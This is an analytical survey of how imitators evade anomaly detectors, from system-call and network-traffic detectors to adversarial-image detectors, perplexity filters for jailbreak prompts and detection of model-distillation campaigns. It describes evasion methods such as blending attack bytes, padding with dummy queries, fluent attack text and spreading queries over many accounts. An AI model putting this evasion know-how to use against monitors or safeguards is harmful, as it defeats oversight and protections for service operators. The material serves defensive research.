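Researchers have tested detectors against imitation in program behaviour, network traffic, malicious files, doctored images and prompts to language models. The imitations usually evaded detection, but the effort required varied widely, and several of the best-known results come from narrow experiments.

### Runs of system calls

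In 2002, Wagner and Soto tried to evade pH, a detector that counts a program's unfamiliar runs of six consecutive system calls. Its record of familiar runs amounts to a very coarse density estimate, because it accepts a run that occurred once as readily as one that occurred a million times. pH also slows the program down, doubling the delay for each unfamiliar run among the last 128 calls.

Li and Das (2004), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, worked out exactly what such a detector can catch. They studied stide, a close relative of pH. They call a sequence foreign if it never occurs in the training records. If $m$ is the length of the shortest foreign sequence in an attack, a detector that looks at runs of $\omega$ calls catches the attack exactly when

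$$m\le\omega.$$

Suppose the training records contain only the sequence *abc*, and an attack makes the calls *abaa*. A detector that checks single calls flags nothing, because *a* and *b* both appear in the records. A detector that checks pairs of consecutive calls flags *ba* and *aa*, which do not appear there.

An imitator can therefore evade pH by making every run of six calls match one in the training records. Checking longer runs makes evasion harder, but it also requires more training records, because a genuine program is more likely to produce an unrecorded run when the runs are long, and each unrecorded run causes a false alarm.

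Wagner and Soto expressed the imitator's problem in terms of two sets. Let $A$ be the sequences that the detector accepts, and $M$ the sequences that do the attacker's job, including all their padded versions. Imitation is possible if and only if

$$A\cap M\neq\varnothing.$$

A finite-state machine can describe each set, so a program can find a sequence that belongs to both or prove that none exists. In the tests, the search took less than a second. An operator could run the same check on their own detector.

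The researchers trained pH on a file-transfer server over two days, with hundreds of large downloads, and confirmed that it detected a ready-made attack. They searched for a version of the attack that pH would accept but found none, because three of the attack's system calls could not occur in any sequence that pH accepted. They then changed the attack's goal from opening an interactive session on the machine to adding an account to the password file. This time they found a sequence of about 135 calls that contained no unfamiliar runs, and eight of those calls carried out the attack. The detector still limited the attacker, who had to give up the interactive session and decide in advance what to do.

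The paper is influential, but its evidence is limited. Wagner and Soto never built the sequence into a working attack or ran it against a protected machine. They checked it with stide, which is stricter than pH. They tested one attack on one server program in one configuration, and pH was the only detector whose source code they could obtain. They didn't measure how well an attacker could predict the records of a particular machine. They claim that the risk exists but don't estimate its size.

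### Byte frequencies in network traffic

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) describes a fuller test against PAYL, a detector that records how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets and flags packets that differ too much from the average. PAYL is close to the centroid detector, with 256 features. It keeps a separate average for each packet length and each port (the number that identifies a network service), which is a crude way of handling a multimodal population. A second version counts the 65,536 possible pairs of adjacent bytes.

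Fogla and colleagues trained both versions on 14 days of web traffic. They first tried an existing tool that gives every copy of an attack a different appearance and pads it to look more normal. With suitable thresholds, both versions caught every copy. They then re-encoded the attack so that its byte frequencies closely followed those of normal traffic, and divided it among several packets to leave more room for padding. The table shows how many full-size (1,460-byte) packets the attack needed to get past PAYL.

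| False positive rate | Single bytes | Pairs of bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 |

When the operator accepted a thousand times as many false alarms, the attacker had to send only one or two more packets. Shorter packets made blending harder. With 418-byte packets and a 10% false positive rate, the attack needed 17 packets against the version that counts single bytes and 12 against the version that counts byte pairs, but no operator could tolerate that many false alarms. Counting pairs helped only marginally because normal packets also vary more in their pairs, so the operator has to set a higher alarm threshold.

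The attacker needed very little data. His estimate of the single-byte averages settled after 8 to 14 packets, and his estimate for pairs after 18 to 40. An imitator needs far fewer samples than the section on features describes because he only has to find one place inside the accepted region, not estimate the whole density.

Fogla and Lee prove in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* that finding the best possible match is, in general, NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. But they also show how to translate the problem into standard ones for which existing software finds near-optimal answers. An attacker only needs a match that passes the threshold, so this difficulty gives the operator little protection.

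PAYL measured only byte counts, and the blended packets still carried a working attack. Fogla and colleagues acknowledge that detectors that look for executable code inside a packet might have caught them. That analysis takes more computation than counting bytes, which is a drawback when a detector must keep up with a fast network.

### Density estimates in the attacker's hands

Biggio and colleagues' objective for an attacker, given in the previous section, combines the estimated suspicion score with a KDE of benign examples, weighted by $\lambda$. Their main experiment used malicious PDF files, where each feature is the number of times a certain keyword occurs in the file's structure. The attacker can only add content, so they required $x\ge x^0$, meaning that no count may decrease.

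They used 500 malicious files and 500 benign ones, split at random into halves for training and testing, and averaged the results over five splits. There were about 100 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 occurrences in total. Each classifier had a false positive rate of 0.5%. The attacker ran the search once without the density term ($\lambda=0$) and once with it ($\lambda=500$), and the results differed by type of classifier:

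- A linear classifier almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions without the density term. The attacker simply kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached its cap, then moved on to the next. The density term slowed him down by drawing him away from this direct route.
- A support vector machine with a bell-shaped kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, was harder to evade. With the setting that Biggio and colleagues single out, the density term made evasion significantly more likely.
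- A neural network looked very robust without the density term, but only because its score was almost flat far from the boundary, which gave the search no direction to follow. The density term supplied a direction, and many more files got through.

Without the density term, an attacker who trained a substitute classifier on only 100 files did nearly as well as one who knew the real classifier. The attacker with the substitute labelled those files by querying the real classifier.

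None of the three classifiers was a density-based detector. Each had learned to separate malicious files from benign ones using examples of both, so it could give a low suspicion score to a file unlike anything in either group. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this by altering a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7. The altered image barely resembled a 7 without the density term, and looked like a mixture of the two digits with it. A density check alongside the classifier would probably reject the first image, so an attacker would have to produce something closer to the second. This is why they advise drawing the boundary more tightly around benign files, which a later section discusses.

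### Doctored images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, while people still see the original object. In 2017 Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed using a KDE to catch such images. This is the detector from the first section, which uses the output of the network's last hidden layer as the image's profile. If $z(x)$ is that output and $X_t$ is the set of training images with the label $t$ that the network has given to $x$, the score is

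$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth is $\sigma$. Carlini and Wagner, who tested the detector, print this formula without the minus sign, which would give the highest scores to the images furthest from the training data. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) prints it correctly.

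Measuring density in the network's last hidden layer is sensible because that layer reflects what an image shows better than the raw pixels do. If a picture of a cat has been altered just enough for the network to call it a dog, it might well lie at the edge of the region where dog images fall in that layer.

Carlini and Wagner found that the detector failed on the CIFAR-10 photographs even against an attacker who didn't know about it. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density than the original photograph, so any threshold that flags the adversarial image also flags the original. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most 20 percentage points, and the AUROC can't be higher than 0.68.

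The detector worked on MNIST's handwritten digits against attackers who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then tested it on the same digits with an attacker who knew about it and penalised any altered image whose density was below that of the median training image. The attack still succeeded, but it had to change the images more. The mean distortion, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pixels, rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.81 with it. At that level, people begin to notice that something is wrong with the images. Two other detectors in the same study, which used networks trained to recognise adversarial images, raised the distortion on MNIST by only about 10%.

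Keeping the detector's data secret didn't help. In another test, the defender built the KDE from 95% of the training images, and the attacker built a separate one from the remaining 5%. The attack succeeded with the same distortion. The attacker still had access to the classifier and lacked only the defender's data.

Carlini and Wagner suggest that the KDE did better on digits because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found that similar methods resist attack on MNIST. They also warn against relying on MNIST, because another detector succeeded there due to a quirk of the dataset. That detector looked for unusual variation in directions along which ordinary images hardly vary, much like the distance from the diagonal line in the section on features. On MNIST these directions correspond mostly to border pixels, which are nearly always black in genuine images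 but slightly grey in adversarial ones. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared when the detector was tested on them. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by not changing images along those directions.

Researchers also tried maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test that compares two whole sets of images. It failed to distinguish 100 adversarial digits from genuine ones, and failed again with 10,000 photographs. In theory, the full test detects any difference given enough data, but it is infeasible to compute, so researchers use an approximation. The two sets may therefore have had different distributions that the approximation couldn't tell apart.

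### Training the network to help the detector

Pang and colleagues kept Feinman's detector and changed how the network learns. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the correct label $y$ a high probability. Theirs minimises what they call the reverse cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\neq y}\log F(x)_i,$$

where $L$ is the number of labels and $F(x)_i$ is the probability that the network gives to label $i$. The network learns to give the correct label the lowest probability and to spread the rest evenly over the others. Reversing the signs of its final scores then turns it back into a normal classifier. Accuracy hardly changed.

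The purpose is to gather ordinary images into thin, low-dimensional sets in the last hidden layer. The accepted region can then be thin too, which makes it harder for an imitator to produce an input that falls inside it.

The new training mostly helped against unaware attackers. On CIFAR-10, Feinman's detector with an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.997 against a simple one-step attack, but only 0.754 against a strong attack that made the network very confident of the wrong label. A detector tested only on simple attacks can therefore look much better than it is. The new training raised the AUROC against the strong attack to 0.918.

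Pang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.953 for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 against the standard version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner's own result implies an AUROC of at most 0.68, so the two teams evidently didn't test the same thing. They may have used different networks, bandwidths or attack settings, but Pang and colleagues don't explain the gap. The detector's performance seems to depend heavily on such choices.

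For the informed attacker, they used the attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed against this detector.

| Images | Training | Attacks with density below the training median | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 1% | 17.12 |
| MNIST | new | 77% | 31.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0% | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | new | 12% | 3.89 |

Pang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of an effective defence. The improvement on MNIST is large, but on CIFAR-10 88% of the attacks still reached a density at least as high as that of the median training image. An operator couldn't set the threshold at the median, because that would flag half of the benign images. With a threshold that flagged 1% of benign images, the detector would catch at most the other 12% of attacks, and probably fewer. The 77% on MNIST isn't a detection rate either, since an image can fall below the median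 and still pass.

They also argue that people can easily see the noise in the altered images. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST it is 31.59, about 12% of that scale, which is certainly visible. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.5% of the scale, so the claim is weaker there and rests on a few example images. Carlini and Wagner's distortion of 3.81 on MNIST corresponds to about 35 on the same scale, if their pixel values span a range of 1. That was for an ordinary network, so it's unclear how much of the distortion in the new results comes from the new training.

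Attacks prepared on a substitute network succeeded much less often. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15% of the images prepared on one network fooled another, and on MNIST fewer than half did. The attacker who needed only 5% of the data could use the real classifier, so these results suggest that keeping the network secret protects more than keeping the detector's data secret, at least against this attack.

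A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is safe. Biggio and colleagues' neural network had looked robust only because the search stalled. Carlini and Wagner also struggled at first against another of Feinman's detectors, which measures how much a network's answers vary when parts of it are switched off at random. Their first attack left 60% of the adversarial images detectable because they had set up the search poorly, but they eventually defeated that detector too.

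### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Florian Tramèr (2022) argues in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an adversarial image isn't much easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

Take a classifier with a detector attached, and suppose the pair is robust up to a distance $\varepsilon$. This means that it accepts a benign image $x$ and labels it correctly, and that for any altered image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ it either gives the same correct label or raises an alarm. From this pair one can build a classifier that never raises an alarm:

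1. Given an image $x'$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the pair accepts.
2. Return the label that the pair gives to that image.

If $x'$ is an altered version of $x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of it, the search will find an image that the pair accepts, because $x$ itself is in range and the pair accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ and so within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The pair accepted it, so its label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust up to $\varepsilon/2$.

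The search would take far too long to build a classifier this way in practice, but Tramèr uses the argument to check claims about detectors. Researchers have worked for years on robust classifiers with limited success, so if a detector's reported results imply a classifier much more robust than any yet built, the detector is probably weaker than reported. Tramèr found that the claims for 11 of 13 published detectors implied such a classifier.

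The argument covers every kind of detector, including density-based ones, but it doesn't rule them out. The classifier it derives from a robust detector is robust only at half the distance and needs a search too large to run, so it could exist even if no practical robust classifier does. The argument also applies only when the adversary makes a small change to a benign input whose correct label is known. A thief who behaves like a batch customer isn't altering any particular customer's record, so the theorem doesn't apply to him.

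### Perplexity filters for prompts

A perplexity filter applies the same idea to text. A language model gives each token, a word or part of a word, a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold.

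Researchers proposed such filters after automated attacks began to produce near-gibberish strings that made language models ignore their safety training. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used the small model GPT-2 to score prompts containing these strings and found extremely high perplexities. But when they tested a wide range of ordinary prompts, false positives were a serious problem for a filter based on perplexity alone. They largely solved this by training a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. The classifier needs examples of attacks to train on, so it loses the main advantage of density-based screening, which is that it doesn't need them.

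Plenty of harmless text is hard to predict. A list of part numbers, a fragment of code or a message full of typos may score high, and so may the translator's rare language if the scoring model has seen little of it. The choice of model therefore determines whose writing looks suspicious, as the choice of coordinates did in an earlier section.

Averaging over the whole prompt also makes a short strange passage harder to detect, so some filters score one short window at a time. This gives benign text more chances to cause a false alarm. A 3,000-token document contains 300 separate ten-token windows. If one benign window in 10,000 exceeds the threshold and the windows are independent, about 3% of benign documents of this length raise a false alarm.

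Attack text that reads fluently weakens these filters, because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is and not what the prompt asks for.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, applied the approach of Carlini and Wagner's study on a larger scale, testing 12 recent defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of them. The 12 defences were of several kinds, so the result isn't specific to density estimates. It affects how to interpret the more encouraging traffic results in *IDSMorph* (2026), where imitation lowered the detector's performance by only a few points, because those imitators followed fixed strategies and did not adjust them to get past the detector.

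## Can an AI service catch imitators by examining many queries together?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

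Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. By its account, the developers went through proxy services that resell access, and one service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That service mixed their queries with other customers' unrelated requests, which made the developers' queries harder to find. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Fortune (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, the accounts spread their requests over different access keys and cloud providers.

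Any one of these queries could have come from an honest customer. In an approximate example from Anthropic, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Scoring each query by how common it is would give the operator no reason to flag it. But variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. To notice this, the operator has to screen more than single queries, such as an account, a group of accounts or a window of traffic.

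Some of the signals Anthropic reports come from the queries, which were highly repetitive, concentrated on a few topics, and well suited to training a model. Others come from the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot hid its coordination by using hundreds of accounts of different types, but their request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

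### The accusations and the replies

All of this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three developers and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. It published totals and descriptions but no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many campaigns it missed or how many honest customers it banned. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

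Anthropic's accusations have since grown. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* describes a letter to US senators in which Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it went to press. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the charge to seven Chinese developers and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

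The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and covers OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too. Chen and Li report this reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) and object that the agencies provided no evidence. On 30 September, OpenAI said that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, as IBTimes UK also reports.

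Some evidence comes from outside the US companies and agencies. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that Chinese researchers and companies widely use the output of US models to train domestic ones. This makes large distillation campaigns more plausible, but it doesn't show who ran which fraudulent accounts.

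### Do one client's queries look natural?

Researchers were trying to detect query-based copying well before these campaigns. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) dealt with attackers who copy an image classifier by sending it pictures and recording the labels it returns. These attackers usually had only a few real pictures. After sending those, they made synthetic ones by shifting each picture a fixed step in a direction that would teach their copy the most.

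PRADA examines each client's queries in three steps:

1. When a picture arrives, measure its distance to the nearest earlier picture that received the same label. To save memory, PRADA compares it only with a well-spread selection of the earlier pictures.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard those more than three standard deviations from their mean and compute the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W$ for the rest. $W$ is close to 1 when the values look like draws from a normal distribution.
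3. Raise an alarm if $W$ is below a threshold $\delta$.

The method relies on distances between random points in a bounded space being close to normally distributed, because with many features each distance combines many small differences (see the earlier section on features). Synthetic pictures made with a fixed step have distances that bunch at a few values, which lowers $W$. PRADA never estimates how common a query is, and it needs benign queries only to choose $\delta$.

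On MNIST's handwritten digits, with the threshold $\delta$ at 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms on simulated benign clients. It detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries; in both, the attacker had switched from real to synthetic pictures at query 100. It needed 5,560 queries to detect another attack, which began with random noise. PRADA did worse on GTSRB, a data set of German traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.87 it missed one attack, because the attack's large steps happened to produce natural-looking distances. A threshold of 0.94 caught that attack but caused many false alarms on series of photographs like those a car takes as it approaches a sign.

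Juuti and colleagues then considered an attacker who knew the method and its threshold. This attacker could send dummy queries, useless for training, to fill the gaps in the distribution of distances. The table shows how many extra queries this would take for one of the attacks.

| Images | Useful queries | Dummy queries needed | Useful share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,600 | 14,274 | 10% |
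| GTSRB | 6,680 | 41,160 | 14% |

Across all the attacks, the attacker needed about three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. Juuti and colleagues call these figures a lower bound because they calculated which distances would restore the normal shape but did not make pictures with those distances. One way of making them, adding random noise to ordinary pictures, did not work.

Attackers can evade PRADA much more easily by spreading their queries across several accounts, as Juuti and colleagues acknowledge. PRADA judges each client separately and only after collecting more than 100 distances. An attacker who divides 1,600 queries among 16 accounts sends 100 from each, so PRADA never tests any of them. Fifteen extra accounts thus replace 14,274 dummy queries. The 6,680 traffic-sign queries would require 67 accounts.

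He can also avoid synthetic pictures altogether. Later researchers found that PRADA misses extraction with natural images, because the distances between them look natural. It also transfers badly to text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied PRADA's original procedure to queries for language models. It raised alarms on 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms didn't help tell the two apart. Changing PRADA to flag unusually high values of $W$ as well as unusually low ones raised its average detection rate by 30 percentage points in their tests. PRADA's assumption that benign queries are the ones whose distances look normally distributed doesn't hold reliably for text.

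### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong propose a detector that compares a whole window of queries with past benign queries. It checks whether the window has a different mix, regardless of whether any single query is odd.

They use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the statistical test that failed to distinguish doctored images from genuine ones in Carlini and Wagner's study. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the benign queries, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the queries in the window, and $k$ a kernel, which gives two queries a similarity near 1 when they are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. The estimate is

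$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average.

MMD is closely related to kernel density estimation. With a normal kernel, and apart from a constant factor, it amounts to making a KDE from each set and integrating the squared difference between the two:

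$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\;\propto\;\int\big(\hat f_X(z)-\hat f_Y(z)\big)^2\,dz.$$

The estimator leaves out each query's similarity to itself for the same reason that a leave-one-out density leaves out a unit's own bump.

The earlier service has equal numbers of light users and batch users. Suppose an imitator's units all sit in the middle of the batch cluster. At a suitable bandwidth, two units have a similarity of about 1 if they are in the same cluster and about 0 if they are not. The average similarity is then 0.5 within the benign set, 1 within the imitator's set, and 0.5 between the two, so the squared discrepancy is $0.5+1-2\times0.5=0.5$. A density threshold accepts each of the imitator's units, but the set as a whole is conspicuous because it includes no light users.

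To apply this to text, Liu and colleagues turn each query into a list of numbers with a sentence encoder, a small neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together. They set the kernel's bandwidth from the median distance between benign queries and average over kernels with half, one, two and four times that bandwidth. The operator needs no examples of attacks to set the alarm threshold, only comparisons between many pairs of benign batches. The threshold is the value that 95% of these comparisons fall below.

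They tested the detector on fourteen pairings of extraction queries with benign ones. The extraction queries were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The benign queries included chat logs, film reviews and news. Each window held 1,500 queries, and the attacker's share varied. The table compares MMD with three of the six other methods they adapted to the same windows. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the benign average, adjusted for how much benign queries vary in each direction. DATE is an anomaly detector for text.

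| Method | False positive rate | Detection at 5% attacker share | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance catches more of the windows in which 5% of the queries are the attacker's, but only by flagging one benign window in seven. The service that receives 10 million requests a day would fill about 6,700 windows of 1,500 queries each day. MMD would raise about 20 false alarms a day on that traffic, and Mahalanobis distance nearly 950. An alarm doesn't identify which of the 1,500 queries are the attacker's, so an analyst has more to examine than after an alarm on a single request.

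A threshold at the 95th percentile would normally give a false positive rate of 5%, but the measured rate is 0.3%. This is probably partly because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while the detector averages each new window's score over 20 benign batches. Averaging roughly halves the chance variation, so benign windows exceed the threshold less often. The measured rate is also based on only about six false alarms in 2,100 benign windows.

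The detector doesn't depend on one particular encoder. With five encoders, the false positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%, while the detection rate at a 5% share varied more, from 52% to 72%.

Most of the benign queries in these pairings came from a single task, such as judging film reviews. Text derived from Wikipedia is easy to tell from a window of film reviews, but it would be less conspicuous on a general-purpose chat service, where customers ask about many subjects. One setting is closer to such a service because it compares medical extraction questions with medical questions from real chat logs. Liu and colleagues found this setting to be one of the easier ones, and found Wikipedia-derived text harder to detect when the attacker's share was low.

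They also tested attackers who tried to evade the detector, but only when the attackers were copying a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One version of the attack penalised queries that increased the discrepancy, and another picked queries closer to the region the detector accepts.

| Attack | Detection at 5% share | Detection at 10% share or more | Copy's accuracy |
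|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Penalised | 70% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Close to accepted region | 78% | 100% | 67.1% |

Evasion helped a little at the lowest share and not at all at the others. It also lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 points. Guessing gets about half of these sentences right, so the original copy was about 26 points better than guessing and the evasive copies about 17. The attacker lost about a third of that advantage and was still caught at least 70% of the time. However, Liu and colleagues say that stronger attackers could choose from a larger pool of queries, or rewrite their queries in the style of ordinary ones. Khilar's rewritten mathematics questions did evade the detectors they were tested against.

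### How dilution hides an imitator

The steep fall in detection between a 10% share and a 5% share follows from how MMD responds to dilution. Let $p$ be the density of benign queries, $q$ the density of extraction queries, and $r$ the share of the window that is extraction. The density of the mixed window differs from the benign density by

$$(1-r)\,p+r\,q-p=r\,(q-p).$$

MMD squares this difference, so

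$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P,(1-r)P+rQ\big)=r^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q).$$

When extraction queries make up 5% of a window, the signal is $0.05^2$, or 1/400, of what it would be if they filled the window. In the two-cluster example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.00125.

The detector can reliably pick up such a signal only if it is large compared with the score's chance variation. In a benign window of $n$ units, the share from batch users typically differs from 50% by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. MMD squares this difference, so chance adds an amount of order $1/n$ to the score. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore proportional to $r^2n$. If an attacker halves his share of the traffic, the operator needs a window four times as large to detect him equally well.

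Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five of their pairings, and their results fit this rule.

| Window | Attacker share | $r^2n$ | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

Detection rises with $r^2n$ throughout. If $r^2n = 15$ is enough for a detection rate of about 94%, then a 5% share needs a window of 6,000 queries, a 1% share needs 150,000, and a 0.1% share needs 15 million. Lowering the threshold also raises detection, but it helps less and causes false positives. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from the 95th to the 90th percentile, detection at a 5% share rose from 74.4% to 83.6%, and false positives rose from zero to 1.6%.

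Real traffic changes from hour to hour and from month to month, so an imitator with a 1% share can be hard to find even though a busy service could collect 150,000 queries in minutes. Larger windows reduce only the variation due to sampling. Suppose the batch users' share of genuine traffic rises from 50% to 51% at the end of a quarter. In the two-cluster example, this produces exactly the same discrepancy as an imitator with a 2% share. An operator who doesn't want an alarm every quarter has to tolerate that discrepancy, and then can't detect this imitator at a 2% share, however large the window. Liu and colleagues recommend recalibrating the detector on recent benign traffic, but the imitator's queries could then become part of the reference, as the next section discusses.

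A perfect imitator has $\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = 0$, consistent with the total variation bound, and the relays described earlier might come close. According to Anthropic, however, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for traces of certain coding tools and relayed some of those requests to Claude. This selection shifts the mix of topics away from that of a general chat service, but Claude's genuine customers also use coding tools heavily, and the reference should include them.

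### Splitting traffic across accounts

If pooling everyone's queries dilutes the imitator's, the service can instead test each account separately, but a campaign that uses many accounts can make this very slow. The table shows the average query rate per account in several campaigns, calculated from Anthropic's figures, and how long an account would take to send 1,500 queries at that rate.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day | Days to reach 1,500 |
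|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | about 860 | 2 |
| Alibaba, April to June | almost 25,000 | about 26 | 59 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 1,500 | about 13 | 113 |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 5,380 | about 6 | 269 |

In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, the average account sent about 670 exchanges in total, so it never reached 1,500. The US agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. An account with 860 exchanges a day might stand out, but one with six a day looks like a light user.

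An account that sends only extraction queries can be detected without a window of 1,500, because those queries make up 100% of its traffic. But honest accounts can look just as unusual. Liu and colleagues drew their benign windows from a pool of ordinary queries, and a real customer's queries aren't a random sample of everyone's. A customer who sends only batch work has a window with a discrepancy of 0.5 in the two-cluster example, the same as the imitator's. The translator from the first section would look even more unusual. The false positive rate could therefore be far higher than 0.3% when measured on single accounts. The operator can instead compare each account with its own past queries, but a new account has none.

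Proxy services weaken the signal further by mixing in other customers' requests. The attacker in PRADA had to pay for dummy queries, but a proxy service's customers pay for the requests that serve as its cover traffic. Those requests are also genuine, so nobody has to craft them to pass a test of whether they look natural.

The operator can recover the signal by linking a campaign's accounts. Suppose a campaign runs 300 accounts on the service with 10 million queries a day. Each account sends 100 queries a day, of which 10 are for extraction and 90 are ordinary queries from unrelated customers. The operator can pool a day's queries in several ways.

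| Accounts pooled | Queries | Extraction share | $r^2n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign account | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| 15 campaign accounts | 1,500 | 10% | 15 |
| 15 campaign accounts and 15 others | 3,000 | 5% | 7.5 |
| The whole service | 10 million | 0.03% | 0.9 |

By Liu and colleagues' figures, the detection rate is about 5% for one account alone and about 94% for 15 linked accounts. Pooling queries from the entire service detects imitators no better than examining one account, even before allowing for changes in genuine traffic. If the operator linked all 300 accounts, those accounts would fill a window of 1,500 queries in 72 minutes.

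More generally, let a group of $G$ accounts include $C$ from the campaign, each account sending $w$ queries, and let $r$ now be the extraction share within each campaign account. The group's signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to

$$\left(\frac{rC}{G}\right)^2 Gw=\frac{r^2C^2w}{G}.$$

If the group contains only campaign accounts, $C$ equals $G$ and the ratio grows with every account added. Each unrelated account increases only $G$, which lowers the ratio. Collecting more data therefore helps only an operator who can link accounts accurately, and for that operator larger campaigns are easier to detect.

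Query content is a poor guide to which accounts belong together, because the cover traffic varies from account to account. Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and request metadata are more useful, and Anthropic says it used these signals to attribute the campaigns. An imitator whose queries look ordinary still has to pay for his accounts and connect to them from somewhere. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious activity to an organisation before acting, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. It says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

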